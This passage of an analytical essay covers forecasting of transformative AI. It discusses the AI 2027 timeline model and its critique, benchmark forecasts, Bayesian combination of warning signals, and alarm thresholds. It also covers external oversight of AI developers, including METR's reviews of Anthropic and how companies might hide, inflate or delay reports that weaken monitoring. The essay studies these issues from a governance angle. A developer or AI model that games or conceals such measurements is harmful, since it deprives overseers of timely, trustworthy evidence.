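In the formula, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. With 66 years left, the first doubling takes 33 years, the second 16.5, the third about 8, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 66 years.

Yakovenko shows the same thing with the inverse of the population. If dN/dt = N²/C, where C is a constant, then

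d(1/N)/dt = −1/C

so 1/N falls by the same amount every year. A straight line that keeps falling must reach zero, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Under exponential growth, 1/N halves again and again and never gets there.

The choice of formula therefore guarantees an end date, and the data only determine when it falls, which they do poorly. Yakovenko cites a study by Johansen and Sornette that tried end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000. Each gave an exponent within 14% of 1, which he considers consistent with a simple hyperbola.

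Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite by any particular date. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on), the doubling times shrink toward zero, but their total grows without limit. If each doubling instead takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, the total is finite, so growth becomes infinite by a definite date. This difference is central to the dispute over *AI 2027*.

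### The curve in AI 2027

The scenario's timeline model, by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning AI that does the coding work of AI researchers about 30 times as fast and as cheaply. One version extended the trend in METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate until it reached a threshold, which Lifland set at tasks that take a person ten years and Jurkovic set at tasks that take a month and a half. Each gave roughly 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

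In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which turned this description into an equation. The doubling times form a geometric series, which gives:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(−6.58)

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the 10% reduction. The exponent of 6.58 follows from α. The horizon becomes infinite at t = T₀/α, 45 months after the start. This is von Foerster's formula with a different exponent.

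The starting horizon does not appear in the end date, so it hardly affects the forecast. Suppose the threshold is ten years of work at 2,000 hours a year, and that AI gives no help to research.

| Starting horizon | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45 months | 234 months |

Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the superexponential forecast by eight months and the exponential one by more than thirteen years. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because many runs used curves without an end date.

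The critique also showed that the data barely restricted the choice of curve. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters, and the difference in fit was negligible. The superexponential curve gave an infinite horizon by 2030. The other curve, which accelerates more gently and has no end date, gave a horizon of a few months by then. The critique then listed six curves that could each be defended with a plausible argument about which points to trust.

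| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*, Jurkovic's values, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doubling time at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration without an end date | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | never | never |

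titotal endorsed none of them. The critique also found that one part of the model disagreed with its authors' own beliefs. Run backwards, its equation for AI's help with research implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

### The replies and the data of 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, withdrew one of their arguments for the curve, and agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent their model. They kept their main claim, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and said the model still gave this more than a 10% chance without any built-in acceleration.

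Their main argument for the curve's shape was that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. The objection was that the curve takes the horizon from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, which is too short for any developer to add much computing power or data. Lifland's revised model, released that June, treated the 10% reduction as uncertain and let the acceleration begin later. Its median forecast was 2029 or 2030, depending on the method.

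Other readers disagreed about how much the faults mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* calls the critique "phenomenal". Its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero in a private run of the code because it looked suspicious.

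The 2026 data support parts of both positions. In April the AI Futures Project calculated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario had a superhuman coder arriving about two years after publication, so at that pace it would take about three years and arrive in 2028. The two steepest curves on titotal's list projected horizons of a month and a half by the middle of 2026, which models did not reach. METR's long-run trend, with a doubling every seven months, was too slow. The curve with a constant doubling time at the 2024–25 pace has fit best so far.

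The *AI 2027* curve is harder to judge. The table starts each curve at 15 minutes in April 2025 and again leaves out AI's help with research.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon, November 2026 | 80% horizon, November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months, then 10% shorter each time | 9 hours | 540 hours |
| Constant 4.5 months | 5 hours | 30 hours |
| Constant 3.5 months | 11 hours | 116 hours |

By November 2026, models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, at a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon has usually been about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which would make it roughly ten hours. That fits the first and third rows equally well, but the doubling times slightly favour the third. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that the horizons of recent models were doubling about every 3.5 months, and the November figure was 3.6 months. On the *AI 2027* curve,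 the doubling time should have fallen to about 2.6 months by then. Both measured figures are averages over many months, so they could hide some shortening, but another year of results should separate the curves clearly.

### Forecasts that expected too little

Mathematics benchmarks provide the clearest record of the opposite error. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and more than 50% only by 2025. Steinhardt thought even that pace was surprisingly fast, but the actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%.

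In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts predicted mid-2025 results on three benchmarks and when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute later calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
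|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four outcomes was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65, but that would be the combined ratio only if the outcomes were independent. The same fast progress produced all four, so the real combined ratio is closer to two to four. Both groups underestimated every outcome.

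Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of more recent forecasts and found the same ranking. The public and the superforecasters were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

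Todd's forecast was also too low, though he is more bullish than most. He predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and models reached 94% by September. Scores move fastest in the middle of their range, which accounts for part of the miss. But if FrontierMath scores rise with capability as steeply as in the earlier ECI example, the gap between 32% and 94% equals about three years of progress at the 2025 rate, more than a small error in timing would explain.

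This record does not show that company leaders forecast well in general. They have reasons to predict fast progress whether or not it is coming, so they look accurate in a fast period, just as the superforecasters would have looked accurate in a slow one. Todd's 18 months are also a single period, in which one surprise could have affected many questions at once. The record is good evidence that cautious forecasters are biased about benchmarks and revenue, but weaker evidence that they are equally wrong about transformative AI, which depends on many other things.

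Some forecasters expect a slowdown because they picture an S-shaped curve. Benchmark scores do level off at 100%, but abilities and revenue have no such built-in ceiling, and early data give little indication of where a ceiling lies. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and follow S-shaped curves, one towards a ceiling of 100 and the other towards 1,000. When pure exponential growth would have reached 10, the first is at 9.2 and the second at 9.9. Ordinary noise could hide that difference, although the second quantity will end up ten times as large.

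An S-curve has a ceiling because of its form, whatever the data, just as a hyperbola has an end date. *AI 2027*, for example, fitted an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, with a guessed ceiling of 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out at about 0.5, which implied that models had almost reached it already. Lifland replied that this fit was plainly wrong because the benchmark's reference solutions score 1.0. He was right, but the ceiling of 2.0 was still a guess.

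### Faults the cases share

Forecasters often chose the curve after seeing the data. The shared *AI 2027* graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the stated grounds that their horizons were too short to mean anything. Yet it kept GPT-3.5, whose horizon was eight seconds, compared with two for GPT-3. Adding the missing models made the curve fit worse. Testing on held-out data catches some of this if the forecaster fixes both the formula and the list of models in advance.

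Published error ranges usually leave out uncertainty about the shape of the curve. Von Foerster assumed a hyperbola when he gave a range of five and a half years for the end date. Even with the latest end date in that range and the other values unchanged, his formula gives 19 billion people for 2022, more than twice the actual population. The original *AI 2027* model included ranges for many quantities, but it kept the 10% reduction fixed and left out other faster-than-exponential curves. Forecasters can account for this uncertainty by assigning probability to several curves, which widens the range of dates far more than varying the coefficients of one curve.

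Forecasters also treat the quantity they measured as if it were the event they fear or hope for. An infinite time horizon on METR's tasks would not by itself mean that AI can run a research laboratory. One commenter on the critique pointed out that those tasks are well specified and come with tests, and that a series based on writing or graphic design would give very different horizons. Sceptics make the same mistake when they treat flat productivity statistics as proof that AI is not improving.

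A fitted curve doesn't account for limits on its inputs. Women of childbearing age are about a quarter of the world's people, so the population could grow by only about 25% a year even if each of them had a baby every year and nobody died. Von Foerster's population curve passed that rate at the end of 2022, four years before it reached infinity. OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute could not last because spending could not keep growing that fast. Forecasters should look for such limits when they draw the line, by estimating how many chips, how much money or how many people each further doubling would require.

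Limits can also mislead forecasters who expect a slowdown without saying what will cause it. Every steep trend ends, but population growth sped up for centuries when believers in a fixed carrying capacity would have expected it to flatten. *METR Time Horizons* made its forecast properly by naming a cause. It predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning quickly and would run out of room once it took a sizeable share of their computing power. One commenter added that horizons at an 80% success rate had already returned to the older slope. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but anyone can check whether reinforcement learning has reached that share to tell whether the forecast is early or its mechanism is wrong.

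## Combining the evidence into a judgement

Any one signal can appear in a year when the chance of transformative AI has not changed, so a forecaster has to combine several. She can do this by multiplying likelihood ratios, as long as she states her assumptions first and doesn't count the same evidence twice.

### The procedure

1. Name the hazards to compare. "The chance has gone up" is too vague to test, but "the hazard rose from 3% to 9% a year" is definite enough.
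2. State the prior odds that the rise happened, before looking at the signals.
3. For each signal, estimate how often it would appear if the hazard had risen (the detection rate) and how often it would appear if it had not (the false-alarm rate). The detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio. If the signal did not appear, divide one minus the detection rate by one minus the false-alarm rate.
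4. If signals could share a cause, estimate both rates for each new signal given the signals already counted.
5. Multiply the prior odds by all the ratios, convert the result to a probability, and use it to average the two hazards.

The ratios depend on the hazards chosen. A rise from 3% to 4% would seldom produce a visible break in benchmark scores, so the detection rate would be close to the false-alarm rate and the ratio close to 1. The procedure is therefore much better at detecting large rises than small ones.

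### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% probability, that the hazard rose from 3% to 9% a year, so her average hazard is 3.6%. She then sees renewed claims that transformative AI is near, a break in benchmark scores and a measured speed-up of AI research.

| Signal | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a rise so far | Average hazard |
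|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed claims | 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 11% | 3.7% |
| Benchmark break | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 33% | 5.0% |
| Research speed-up | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 75% | 7.5% |

The claims contribute almost nothing. Without them, the final probability would be 73%.

### Signals that share a cause

The 75% is right only if false alarms in the benchmark and research signals are independent, and they probably aren't. METR's main public evidence that research sped up at Anthropic is an index of benchmark scores. If developers began training more heavily for tests, scores would jump and research would seem to have accelerated, even if the yearly chance of transformative AI had stayed the same.

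The next table uses the same detection and false-alarm rates for each signal but assumes that the two signals tend to appear together. The last column includes the small effect of the renewed claims.

| What the forecaster sees | How often, if the hazard rose | How often, if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 56% | 7% | 8 | 49% |
| Benchmark break only | 24% | 13% | 1.8 | 18% |
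| Research speed-up only | 4% | 3% | 1.3 | 14% |
| Neither | 16% | 77% | 0.2 | 2.5% |

If the hazard has not risen, both signals now appear in 7% of cases, compared with 2% if they were independent. Once the forecaster has counted the benchmark break, the research speed-up has a likelihood ratio of 2 (0.7/0.35) instead of 6. She ends with a 49% probability that the hazard has risen and an average hazard of 6.0%.

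Evidence with a different cause would help her more than another benchmark. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 that shared no cause with the others would take her from 49% back to 75%. A long rise in chip rental prices while manufacturers were delivering many more chips might be such a signal.

Her result is also sensitive to the other inputs. With the same signals, a prior of 5% gives 32%, and a prior of 20% gives 69%. The false-alarm rate of 0.2 for a benchmark break may be too low, since Ho and colleagues' procedure raised a false alarm in 38% of their simulated series. Changing only this rate to 38% lowers her result from 49% to 34%.

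The average hazard of 6.0% applies only to the coming year. If that year passes without transformative AI, the probability that the hazard rose falls slightly, from 49% to 48%.

### When to act

Whether 49% is high enough to act on depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the hazard has risen, C the cost of taking a precaution when it has not, and M the cost of failing to take it when it has. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better when

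p > C / (C + M)

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Probability needed to act |
|---|---|
| One nineteenth as much | 95% |
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times as much | 20% |
| 20 times as much | 5% |

A scientist who waits for 95% certainty before announcing a discovery in effect treats a false claim as 19 times as bad as a missed discovery. That can be sensible, because someone else can make the missed discovery later. But a government that starts preparing too late cannot get the time back. So the same evidence for a rise can be strong enough to act on even if it is too weak to publish as a finding.

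Signals don't always affect the decision. In the example, if a miss is more than about 39 times as bad as a false alarm, the precaution is worth taking even when neither signal appears. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the precaution is not worth taking even when both appear. The signals can matter between these limits. If a miss is five times as bad, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of a real rise is at least 17%. A benchmark break alone is just enough to reach that, but a research speed-up alone is not.

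Precautions also have different thresholds. Requiring companies to report their measurements is a small burden, so weak evidence can justify it. Stopping the training of new models is a far greater burden, so it is justified only if the probability is much higher or the loss it would prevent is much larger.

### Whether false alarms wear people out

A false alarm does harm beyond the wasted precaution if it leads people to ignore the next one. Researchers have studied this most directly with American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms. Meteorologists call this share the false-alarm ratio. It differs from the false-alarm rate in the procedure above, which is how often a signal appears when nothing has changed. By the formula, a 75% ratio is justified only if missing a tornado is at least three times as bad as issuing an unnecessary warning.

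Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Their regression model of deaths and injuries from tornadoes since 1986 accounted for the strength and frequency of tornadoes and the length of advance warning. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios. Casualties are the outcome that matters, but areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the model leaves out.

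Later findings are less clear. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states and matched their answers to five years of warnings in their counties. On average, 87% to 88% of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false alarms, but respondents guessed less than 40%, and their guesses did not correlate with the county's record. The record also did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, and 38% said they would second-guess them.

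These answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. The counties also differed little, since about 30% of respondents lived in one where every warning had been a false alarm. Lim and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 804 people, which found that residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take shelter, although they did not know the ratio either. Another study found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service.

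Warning fatigue is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain. It is a reason to raise C somewhat, but not to wait for near certainty, because missed warnings also damage trust.

Fatigue could be worse with AI because a correct alarm can look false. A tornado either arrives within the hour or doesn't, but with a constant yearly hazard of 9%, there is a 91% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive in the next year and a 62% chance that it doesn't arrive in the next five. Publishing a probability instead of a yes-or-no alarm can reduce the problem. Each reader can then choose a threshold based on how much a false alarm or a missed warning would harm them, and a quiet year doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong.

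### The claim that no alarm will ever sound

A well-chosen threshold is useful only if people act on it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign short of a working AGI will convince everyone that AGI is near. He thinks fire alarms work mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave the building, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time.

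Yudkowsky expects the signs of AGI to be ambiguous, like smoke rather than a fire alarm. Leading experts can be wrong about a technology until shortly before it arrives. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. These examples are hand-picked, and experts have also been right that a technology was decades away. Yudkowsky argues that "decades away" can feel equally convincing whether it is right or wrong.

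He also argues that each achievement can be dismissed because it shows that the task was easier than people thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that a machine could play chess without general methods. We have only one Earth to observe, so we cannot count how often a given sign comes ten years before AGI. The worked example has the same problem. Simulations can show how often a benchmark series appears to break when its trend is constant, but nobody can count how often such a break accompanies a real rise in the hazard, so the 0.8 and 0.2 are partly guesses.

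Yudkowsky's forecast has held up in part. He predicted that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still say that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and people still disagree about how near AGI is. He also expected the heads of major AI research groups to go on dismissing the danger, but in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Worrying about AI has become much more acceptable, but there is still no agreed alarm.

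That fits the reply by Grace (2021), who points out that people often don't leave when a real fire alarm rings. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with the actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks that groups usually respond to danger gradually, as a few people raise a concern, others investigate, and the worry spreads. For example, some scientists were already worried about the ozone layer before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led several countries to ban the chemicals responsible. On this view, people should keep weighing the evidence as it comes in, while allowing for a bias towards looking calm.

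Her evidence is informal, and most of her examples are dangers that people did respond to. She concedes that the process may not be good enough for AI. But she makes the useful point that people build fire alarms. Students leave a dormitory when the alarm rings partly because the university decided beforehand that they must. Neither writing that rule nor following it makes anyone look frightened.

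An alarm that depends on agreement would probably come too late. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* defines such an alarm roughly as an event that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than the writer Brian Christian did at the time. A survey could measure something like that. But if missing a real rise is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile at a probability of 5%, long before 90% of researchers would agree.

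### Thresholds fixed in advance

A rule written beforehand also answers the charge that people worried about AI are always sounding the alarm, because it doesn't have to give a warning every year, and anyone can check how often it does. If it gave false alarms in 5% of years, it would have given three or four since 1956 even if the hazard had never changed. Whoever writes the rule can estimate that rate on past or simulated data before anyone relies on the rule.

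A usable rule has to specify the data series, the method, the value that triggers it, the person or organisation that does the calculation, and the action that follows. It also needs a condition for ending that action, or a false alarm could keep it in place indefinitely. An invented example is "If Epoch AI's slope ratio exceeds 1.5 in two half-yearly updates in a row, large developers must let outside evaluators test their unreleased models. This requirement ends after four updates below 1.2."

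Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speed-up is the closest existing example, but Anthropic, METR and Cotra disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. A rule based on a published estimate instead of the true speed-up would leave less to argue about, and replacing the single threshold with several smaller steps would make it matter less whether an estimate fell just above or just below 2.

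Anthropic has also updated its threshold for the automation of AI research since its previous report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that more detailed statements of the risk thresholds replaced simpler ones. More detail makes a threshold easier to check, but a company that rewrites its threshold as it gets close to it loses much of the benefit of having fixed it in advance. Reporting the result under both the old and new wording would preserve that benefit.

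### Gaming, redaction and delay

If crossing a threshold has consequences, companies have a reason to influence the result. Suppose a company hides half of the research speed-ups it would otherwise report. The detection rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.05, so an alarm still has a likelihood ratio of 6. But the ratio for silence rises from 0.44 to 0.74, which makes silence much less reassuring. If a company that wants to impress investors instead reports a speed-up in half of the cases where it would otherwise have stayed silent, the rates become 0.8 and 0.55, and an alarm has a ratio of only 1.5. Readers therefore need to know whether a company has more reason to hide speed-ups or to overstate them. Anthropic had reasons to do both in November, since it was preparing to sell shares while facing calls for a slowdown.

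Redaction also makes an honest alarm weaker evidence. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that an evaluator would have reported a speed-up whatever the truth was. The chance of such a report is then 0.68 if the hazard rose and 0.28 if it did not, so the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2.4. Showing the redacted evidence to a second evaluator with no ties to the first would restore some of the alarm's strength without making that evidence public.

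Late disclosure leaves less time to act on a warning. METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on 8 May and published its review of the August report on 5 November. The August report's conclusions concerned models from 15 July, so readers of the review were learning where the company had stood 16 weeks before. At twice its old speed, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in more than seven months. Brinsa describes this interval as the window in which oversight either happens or doesn't.

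With ten releases a year, a sensitive CUSUM takes about five months to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and the 16-week delay brings the total to almost nine months. At a hazard of 9% a year, there is about a 7% chance that transformative AI would arrive before the warning.

In September Anthropic said that developers should minimise the gap between their knowledge and the public's. Wheatley reports that the company published methods for measuring how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If other developers used the same methods, their figures would be comparable. But Google's steady trend suggests that the share of research done by AI doesn't show how fast research is going. The measure of computing power is easier to verify, but METR found that growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.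 Outsiders would also need regular, dated estimates of the speed of progress, including progress on unreleased models.
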